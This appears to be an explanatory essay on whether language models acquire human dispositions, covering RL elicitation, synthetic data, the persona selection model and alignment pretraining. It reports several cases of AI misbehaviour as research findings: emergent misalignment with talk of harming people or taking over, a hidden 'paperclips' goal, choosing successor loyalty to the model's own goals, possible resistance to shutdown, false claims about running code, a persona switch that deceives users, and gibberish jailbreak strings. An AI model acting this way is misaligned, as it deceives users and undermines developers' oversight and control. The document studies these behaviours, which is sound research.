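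How often a model succeeds while it is learning may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose it uses the right method in one attempt in 1,000. It has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts, so an evaluator would probably find that the base model "can" solve the problem. But if training samples eight attempts per problem, only 0.8% of these groups contain a success to reward, or about eight groups across 1,000 such problems. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that in its simplified setting, the expected number of such groups determined whether training established a new behaviour. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on luck, so a single training run could mislead in either direction.

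Marks and colleagues cite one study on each side of the question of whether post-training can teach a model new skills. Guo and colleagues (2025, not the team that studied bugs in code) found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data. Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn the skill from scratch. The tasks and methods differ, so both results can be right.

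A later paper by Donoway's group proposes a way to measure the difference. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add up how much worse the model predicts each new training example than the finished model predicts unseen ones:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\ell_i - L_{\text{final}}\big)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ before the model learns from it, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the finished model's average loss on unseen examples. Suppose two models both improve from a loss of 5 to a loss of 1. The first does so after a single example, which gives a total of 4. The second improves steadily over 10,000 examples, which gives about 20,000. The first model probably had the ability already, and the example only identified the task.

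*Bits That Count* applied this measure to real models and found that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. So few parameters can hardly store a new skill, which favours selection for the tasks tested. However, Marks and colleagues expect the case for selection to weaken as developers do more post-training.

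### Reasoning that no longer reads like people's

Many post-trained models write out their reasoning before they answer. When the reward depends only on the final answer, the reasoning doesn't have to resemble human prose. A strong penalty for departing from the base model would keep the wording close to that model's, but without one the wording can drift as long as the answers stay right.

In the experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, the trained model's solutions consistently opened with "Alright, I have this problem". Sixteen of its solutions to the same problem had only 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model. It also used "Wait" 5.7 times per solution, up from 0.3, and wrote twice as much. The drift from human writing is clearer across many solutions than in a single one, because one person thinking aloud might well say any of this, but a thousand people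 would not all begin the same way.

Some of these habits help. Making the base model start with "Alright", with no further intervention, produced 35% of the accuracy gain from reinforcement learning. The opening may lead the model to continue as a writer who works through a problem slowly, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation. Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices.

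A base model's probabilities provide a rough measure of drift. Yue's team found that the trained model's solutions were likely under the base model, while the solutions in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* were unlikely under it. But neither paper compared the solutions with human reasoning, and a base model may have been trained on a lot of machine-written reasoning. Researchers also worry about a stronger form of drift called "neuralese", a language that the model can use but people can't follow. Marks and colleagues expect reasoning to stay readable if the model treats it as the assistant's own thoughts, but they think it's unclear whether models do.

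### Machine-written text on the web

The base model's own sources are changing too, because models now write some of the web. Estimates of how much depend on detectors, and detectors make mistakes. If a share $s$ of pages comes from models, and a detector catches a share $t$ of these but wrongly flags a share $f$ of human pages, it flags

$$s\,t + (1-s)\,f$$

of all pages. Suppose it flags 12% of them and has a $t$ of 80%. If $f$ is 5%, then models wrote 9.3% of the pages, but if $f$ is 10%, they wrote only 2.9%. So a published share means little without both error rates, measured on the same kind of pages.

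The gap between English-only and bilingual pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* doesn't measure the machine-written share of the web, and it includes text that a model only edited. The machine-written share of training data may also differ from that of the web, because filters may keep machine-written pages more or less often than human-written ones. Fluent machine prose, for example, could score well on a filter that looks for text resembling an encyclopedia.

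Training on machine-written pages does not necessarily change how a model predicts human writing. If those pages have a recognisable style, the model can treat their source as one more type of author and still continue human-sounding text as a person would. Detectors of machine-written text have some success, which suggests that this is partly possible. The model cannot distinguish the sources when the text so far gives no clue to its origin, and the distinction is harder to make for human-written pages that a language model has polished.

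### Documents made for training

Developers also add machine-written documents on purpose. They can have a model rephrase web pages, write new documents, or supply worked solutions. Marks and colleagues, for example, recommend generating stories about AI systems that behave admirably and mixing them into the corpus. They say that Anthropic has trained on such material in a separate mid-training phase.

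A model trained on another model's text has its lowest loss when it matches the probabilities used to sample that text, including any changes made during sampling. Suppose a first model learns the 80/20 split between Canberra and Sydney exactly, and a developer samples its text at temperature 0.5. A second model learns from these samples, a third learns from the second's samples at the same temperature, and so on. The table shows the probability of "Sydney", assuming every model fits its data perfectly.

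| | Trained only on the previous model's text | Half human text |
|---|---|---|
| First model (human text only) | 20% | 20% |
| Second model | 5.9% | 12.9% |
| Third model | 0.4% | 11.1% |
| Fourth model | 0.002% | 10.8% |

The minority answer almost disappears within three steps when all the text is machine-written, but settles at just under 11% when half is human-written. Plain sampling would keep it at 20% on average, though rare answers could still disappear by chance. An opinion found in one document in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000 documents, and a model that perfectly fits a sample without that opinion will never express it.

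Rephrasing keeps more of what human writers contributed, because each new document starts from a human one. Ruan and colleagues found that paraphrases helped a small model about as much as a far larger number of new pages, so the useful content evidently survives. Much less of the author's style survives, which is why Miralles-González and colleagues used a model to rewrite text and neutralise its style. A corpus of paraphrases could therefore teach a model what many people know while showing it mostly one way of writing. The paraphrasing model may also correct an author's mistakes, which makes the text more accurate but removes evidence of what that author believed.

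Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, also passes on the results of the stronger model's post-training. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each was allowed, unlike the models they studied that had been trained with reinforcement learning. The distilled model's teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had itself learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The student still learns by imitating written examples, but a machine wrote them, and automatic checks of that machine's answers helped shape how it reasons.

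## Does a model that predicts people acquire their dispositions?

A disposition, such as spite, is a stable tendency to act, choose or react in a certain way across situations. A model might *represent* spite, meaning that its internal state encodes that a character in a story is being spiteful and its predictions change accordingly. It might also *voice* a spiteful character, for instance when a user asks for a letter from a vengeful neighbour. But it would *have* the trait only if it acted spitefully by default, when nobody had asked it to play a part, for example by deliberately doing worse work for a user who had insulted it.

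Pretraining rewards a model for representing spite and for expressing it, because predicting novels well requires both. A model can do both without having inherited spite, which would require it to be spiteful by default and to have acquired that trait from the text.

A base model has almost no default character, since it continues a threatening letter with threats and a recipe with cooking instructions. Post-training gives the model a single character that answers in nearly every conversation. Whether assistants inherit human dispositions therefore depends largely on where this character gets its traits.

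### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues propose an answer they call the persona selection model. In pretraining, the network learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and its traits largely determine how the product behaves. They credit the general idea to earlier writers, including Andreas, Janus and Shanahan. If they are right, much of an assistant's character comes from personas in the corpus, most of which are human.

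Some of the evidence that models acquire human dispositions is that assistants occasionally describe themselves as human. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer mentioned "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's model o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. These claims probably come from human-written text, since no developer would want an assistant to make them, but they show only that the model sometimes speaks as a person with a body.

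Emotional language is closer to a disposition. Claude models express distress at repeated requests for harmful content and joy after fixing a difficult bug. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that directly rewards such expressions. However, Anthropic acknowledges in its shorter summary of their post that there is "some truth" in the idea that developers train assistants to seem human, since it trains Claude to respond warmly. Gemini's panic is better evidence that these expressions come from pretraining, because developers have no reason to reward behavior that appeared to make the model play worse.

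Some of the characters an assistant draws on are not human. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI obsessed with paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal.

Researchers have also looked for the Assistant inside the network. Marks and colleagues cite three 2025 studies that each found a pattern in the network's internal state that corresponds to a trait or character and affects the output.

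- Wang and colleagues studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly harmful after further training. They found a "toxic persona" feature that was more active in these versions. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and weakening it made it behave better. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.
- Chen and colleagues found directions for traits such as "evil", flattery and a tendency to make things up. Prompts and training data can both shift a model along these directions, which suggests that prompting and training change its character in similar ways.
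- Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant Axis", with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful and professional human characters. Pushing a model the other way made it seem to forget that it was an AI assistant. The same axis exists in the base models, before any post-training.

The Assistant Axis is the most relevant of these findings to inheritance because it concerns the character a model plays by default. It suggests that post-training built the Assistant partly from what the network had learned about human professionals. Marks and colleagues warn, though, that features left over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones. In that case, studies would overestimate how much carries over from pretraining.

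### Broad changes after narrow training

Fine-tuning has produced surprising evidence. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and its output in unrelated conversations then included statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, began to answer as if it were the 19th century, for example by giving the number of US states as 38.

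According to the persona selection model, each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. Suppose the network initially assigns a 90% probability to the Assistant being a competent programmer, 9% to an incompetent one and 1% to a malicious one. It is then trained on code containing security holes that nobody asked for. A competent programmer almost never adds such holes, so after enough examples the probability of that character falls close to zero. How the remaining probability is split between the incompetent and malicious programmers depends on how often each adds such holes.

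| How often malicious programmers add holes, compared with incompetent ones | Probability of malice after 10 examples | After many more examples |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 10% | 10% |
| Twice as often | 99% | almost 100% |

In the first row, the examples can't distinguish malice from incompetence, so the two keep their original ratio of one to nine. In the second, every example doubles the odds of malice compared with incompetence, and ten examples multiply them by 1,024. (The calculation treats the examples as independent and ignores the competent type's remaining probability, which is tiny by then.)

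The table also shows a weakness in the argument. Many programmers write insecure code out of ignorance, so if Betley's model had stayed harmless, a supporter of the account could have said that the model correctly inferred incompetence. An account that fits both results gets little support from either, unless someone estimates the ratio beforehand. Researchers could do this by prompting the base model with conversations that contain the insecure code and checking how often it continues the programmer's side with something malicious. The bird names are less open to this objection, because 19th-century writers were surely more likely to use archaic names than modern writers are.

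A better test is inoculation prompting, in which researchers train on the same insecure code but rewrite the user's request to ask for it explicitly. This changes only what the code implies about its writer, who now seems to be following instructions rather than acting maliciously. A model trained this way doesn't become broadly harmful. If insecure code damaged the network in some more direct way, the wording of the request shouldn't matter so much.

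A model can pick up a character's habits from descriptions of the character as well as from the character's own words. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although no training example had shown Pangolin doing so.

### Mistakes that people don't make

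Some assistant behaviour doesn't resemble that of any human character. Models that are strong at maths have ranked 9.11 above 9.9 or miscounted the letters in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

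Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. The number might also have nothing to do with the character, for instance if it were part of a coded message. Only the last possibility would count against the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues attribute most strange mistakes to the network's limited abilities, and the gibberish strings to bugs that disrupt its portrayal of the Assistant. To explain the sum, they suggest that the network has learned two conflicting things about the Assistant, that it is knowledgeable and that it says "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic.

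These explanations are plausible, but together they could explain away almost any behaviour, because researchers can count human-like behaviour as evidence for a persona and inhuman behaviour as a persona badly portrayed. The account is only testable if they can check each explanation separately. For example, they could test whether the network also miscounts the letters in "strawberry" in text where no assistant appears. If it does, the error comes from a limit of the network rather than from the assistant persona.

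The sum is harder to explain this way, because the model had just written the right answer. If Marks and colleagues are right that saying "no" is a habit the network attributes to the Assistant, the same network should make the error less often when it writes a schoolteacher's answer in a story. If the teacher contradicts herself just as often, the error probably has nothing to do with the Assistant's character.

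### The coin flip and its rival explanations

In the previous section's coin-flip test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that the coin would land on heads, which led to the harmless task of calculating the probability of rolling a sum of 7 with two dice. That task is among Claude's most preferred in Anthropic's tests. Tails led to writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply, which is among its least preferred.

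A preference for the word "heads" alone could produce such a result, and every model showed this preference in the coin experiments in an earlier section. The researchers therefore paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones and tested each pair with both assignments of heads and tails, which gave 50 versions. The post-trained model favoured whichever side led to the preferred task, while its base model typically favoured neither.

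The base model's answer is what a good predictor should give, because the tasks don't affect how a coin lands. Post-training therefore made the prediction worse by shifting it towards the Assistant's preferences, even though the user was speaking. This is evidence that the disposition affects more than the Assistant's own lines, but not that it was inherited, because the base model didn't show it. The model may prefer one task, or it may only be avoiding text that leads towards a harmful answer. Repeating the experiment with only harmless tasks, some of which Claude likes better than others, would help to separate these explanations.

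Marks and colleagues describe several views of what lies behind the Assistant, and three of them explain the coin flip differently.

| View | What has goals | Explanation of the coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters. The network is a neutral simulator. | The Assistant's traits leak into other text. |
| Narrative | The story as a whole, which may have a direction of its own. | The network has learned to predict stories that go the Assistant's way. |
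| Shoggoth (a tentacled monster) | The network itself, which plays the Assistant as an actor plays Hamlet. | The network has taken on preferences that mirror the Assistant's. |

These views differ on what it would mean for an assistant to have a human disposition. If the network is a neutral simulator, a kind Assistant is kind in every sense that affects its behaviour. If the network is an agent behind a mask, the kindness belongs to the role, and the agent could drop it when it conflicts with the agent's own goals.

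An intermediate view is that the network has a simple mechanism for choosing among personas. Marks and colleagues illustrate it with a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the network to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray Alice as a liar, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, neither character lies, because Bob honestly doesn't know and nobody asks Alice, but the product still deceives its users. Examining only the characters' traits would not reveal this deception.

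Current evidence counts against the extreme views but doesn't settle the question. Outside the chat format, post-trained models mostly continue documents as base models do, which would be odd for an agent with its own plans. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when it had to continue a plain document with instructions for making anthrax, so it isn't a purely neutral simulator. Researchers have also found features that exist only in post-trained models, though in one study these made up less than 1% of the total.

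Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without imitating people. Programs that started from random parameters and saw no human games have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. Marks and colleagues expect post-training to reuse personas mainly because they are already there, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* calls this persona theory an incomplete model of current and future AI behaviour.

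### Changing what the model reads

Studies of finished models can't show where a disposition came from, so the most direct test is to change the pretraining text and see whether the behaviour changes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for text about AI systems, comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus machine-written documents, which made up about 1% of the training text and described AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. The AI systems chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

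The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one situation, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The added documents described situations comparable to 2,671 of these, which were based on articles and similar sources, but not to the other 1,503, which were based on textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any post-training.

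| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect, which carried over to questions they hadn't covered. The effect of the bad examples was small and didn't carry over. The researchers averaged over both orders of the answers, so a model that ignored the content of the questions would score 50%. The rise from 45% to 51% could therefore mean that the model became less sensitive to the question rather than more inclined to behave badly.

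All four models received the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour also behaved better than the ordinary one. Such documents led to a worse assistant only when Tice and colleagues added them late in training, although Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing that they lead to worse assistants. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove in post-training.

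This is good evidence that descriptions of a kind of character can influence a model's default behavior when developers tell it that it is that kind of character. But choosing between two written options is very different from acting, and the models weren't capable enough for more realistic tests. The researchers trained only one model for each condition, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. Their post-training was also simpler than that of commercial assistants. The good examples didn't protect the models against emergent misalignment.

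*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studies tendencies known from people, rather than the behavior of AI characters, which Tice and colleagues studied. It covers 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice. For example, someone might prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate, although the two are equivalent. The researchers measured each bias by comparing a model's answers to a neutral question and to a version designed to trigger the bias. To test for anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on a judgment, they asked what share of a budget to allocate, with or without first asking whether it should be more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and positive scores mean the model shows the expected human bias.

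Researchers took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on both of the datasets that the original developers had used for them, repeating each combination three times with different random seeds. Models with the same fine-tuning data should have similar biases if the biases come from fine-tuning, while models with the same base should have similar biases if they come from pretraining.

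Pretraining influenced the models' bias scores more than fine-tuning data did, though both influences were weak. Scores were on average 11% closer together among models with the same base than among models with different bases. Sharing fine-tuning data brought them only 4% closer. On a standard measure of how clearly groups separate, which has a maximum of 1, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

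A model can acquire a bias from pretraining that isn't a human bias. On the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure outcomes, the original fine-tuned T5 scored 0.17, which fits the human pattern, while the fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.13, which is in the opposite direction. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument more readily when its conclusion is believable, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data, most models still leaned the same way as their base model.

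The models also scored close to zero on these biases before fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out. That may be right, but OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in training text, so the effect attributed to pretraining may not come from the text alone.

### Byrnes on how people come to act

In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that language model pretraining "magically" turns observations into behaviour, in a way that has no human counterpart. When the network observes that the next letter is "a", training makes it more likely to output "a" in the same context. A person who predicts what someone else will say is predicting sounds, but speaking requires commands to the muscles of the mouth, and there is no simple way to convert one into the other.

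According to Byrnes, people imitate each other because they want to, and that desire ultimately comes from the brain's reward signals. You are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. Pretraining involves no such desire, and the same loss formula applies to the words of admired and despised writers, so the model learns to produce both.

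Byrnes illustrates the difference with Ahmed, who is queuing for ice cream. An observer without social instincts learns that queuing leads to ice cream, which is useful only if she already wants some. Most people also feel some pull to do what others are doing, or sympathy if Ahmed looks sad. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives that an AI wouldn't have unless its developers built them in. On his view, an AI that learned as a brain does but lacked these drives could understand people very well and still treat them as mere tools.

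Byrnes accepts that a model acquires human-like desires, habits and beliefs in pretraining, because they underlie the behaviour it learns to produce. A model can pick up kindness from text without any of the drives that make people kind. He also thinks that today's models are mostly what they seem, because kind behaviour in human text rarely hides a ruthless plan.

He attributes about 99% of current models' competence to imitation, and illustrates this with invented numbers for a difficult proof. A random network would produce the proof with probability $10^{-50}$, a base model with probability 0.1%, and a fully post-trained model with probability 30%. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 powers of ten between the first and the last. But this way of counting favours pretraining, because many of those 47 come from learning to write English and mathematical notation at all. Post-training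 accounts for the other 2.5, which turn a model that almost never finds the proof into one that often does, and it could also change the model's character a lot.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) expects the human influence on models' dispositions to shrink. He argues that AI could far exceed human ability only by searching for whatever actions achieve its goals, and that such a search is ruthless by default. He also thinks that models imitate what people know much better than how people learn. A model could imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but it wouldn't learn the general process by which Joe changes over that month.

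A commenter on the post replied that this is a failure to imitate people, not a problem with imitation. People invent things and pursue goals without being ruthless because they also have social instincts, and a sufficiently good imitator might learn those instincts along with the abilities. Byrnes answered that if models kept learning by themselves for centuries, something would have to select which new ideas to keep, and that selection would gradually replace what they had learned from people. Both agree that current models have acquired some human dispositions, but they disagree about whether those dispositions would survive much more training of another kind.

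### From a different task to a different mind

Yudkowsky draws the stronger conclusion that a system trained on a task unlike being human will probably not think like a human. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page on the website for his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that predicting something doesn't usually turn the predictor into it. On this view, the friendly behaviour of ChatGPT or Claude is a mask over something that isn't very human-like.

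Byrnes rejects this argument, although he too is very pessimistic about AI. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) also dispute two of Yudkowsky's arguments, from 2008 and 2023, and four by other writers. They ask whether an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity's survival, and an imitator could be safe without having a human mind. The chess network that internally represents a threat but still plays a beginner's blunder supports Yudkowsky on one point, because it shows that a model can produce human behaviour through a non-human process.

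Unlike weather forecasts, a language model's predictions can cause the events they describe. When the model is used as an assistant, software samples from its predictions about what the Assistant would do and carries out the result. If the model predicts that the Assistant would delete a file, the software deletes it. So for everyday behaviour, it makes little difference whether the model is spiteful or only predicts a spiteful Assistant in every conversation.

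The difference could matter in unfamiliar situations, where the Assistant's character doesn't determine what the network does and the network's other properties may. The persona features are some evidence against a complete separation between the Assistant and the network, because the network uses the same internal machinery for the Assistant as for the people in its corpus. But an actor could also use the same knowledge of human nature for every role, including one he plays all day, and still be distinct from his characters. The coin flip shows that preferences can spread from the character to other text, at least after post-training.

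### Dispositions that text can carry

A model can most easily pick up a disposition from text when both the trigger and the reaction appear in words. For example, people apologise after being corrected, defend claims they have just made, and return insults. A corpus contains many of these exchanges, and an assistant regularly meets the same triggers in its conversations.

A model may also acquire a disposition to panic, even though it lacks the racing heart and stress hormones of human panic. Stories and forum posts connect danger with panicky language, and panicky language with bad decisions, so a model that continues such a text in character should make worse decisions too. This would explain Gemini's poor play in Pokémon, but Gemini might equally have started to write panicky text because it was already playing badly. Researchers could test this by suppressing the panicky language and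 checking whether the play improves.

Hunger is different because its trigger is in the body. Byrnes points out that the brain's reward system makes eating good for a hungry person and pain bad. A model can describe hunger accurately and write as a starving sailor, but it has no falling blood sugar to make it hungry during an unrelated conversation. The same is true of fatigue and thirst. These reactions can appear only when there is a reason for them in the text, as when Claude used the word "our" while writing about cravings.

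Childhood also leaves people with dispositions whose origins aren't in any document. A person may be wary of dogs because one bit her, or may work hard for praise because her parents rarely gave it. If her writing reveals either trait, a model can infer it and continue the text in the same way. But the bite changed how she acts everywhere, while the model's inference lasts only as long as the text supports it. The model would be wary of dogs by default only if post-training selected a character who is.

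A model can also acquire a disposition from text without having the original reason for it. People fear death because evolution shaped them to survive, and most characters in fiction resist being killed. If the Assistant draws on these characters, it might resist being switched off, even though it has no body to protect and developers can restart it. Marks and colleagues note that the corpus contains few characters who are comfortable with being shut down, having no lasting memory or existing in many copies. They want to add stories about admirable AI, which could give the model such characters to draw on instead.
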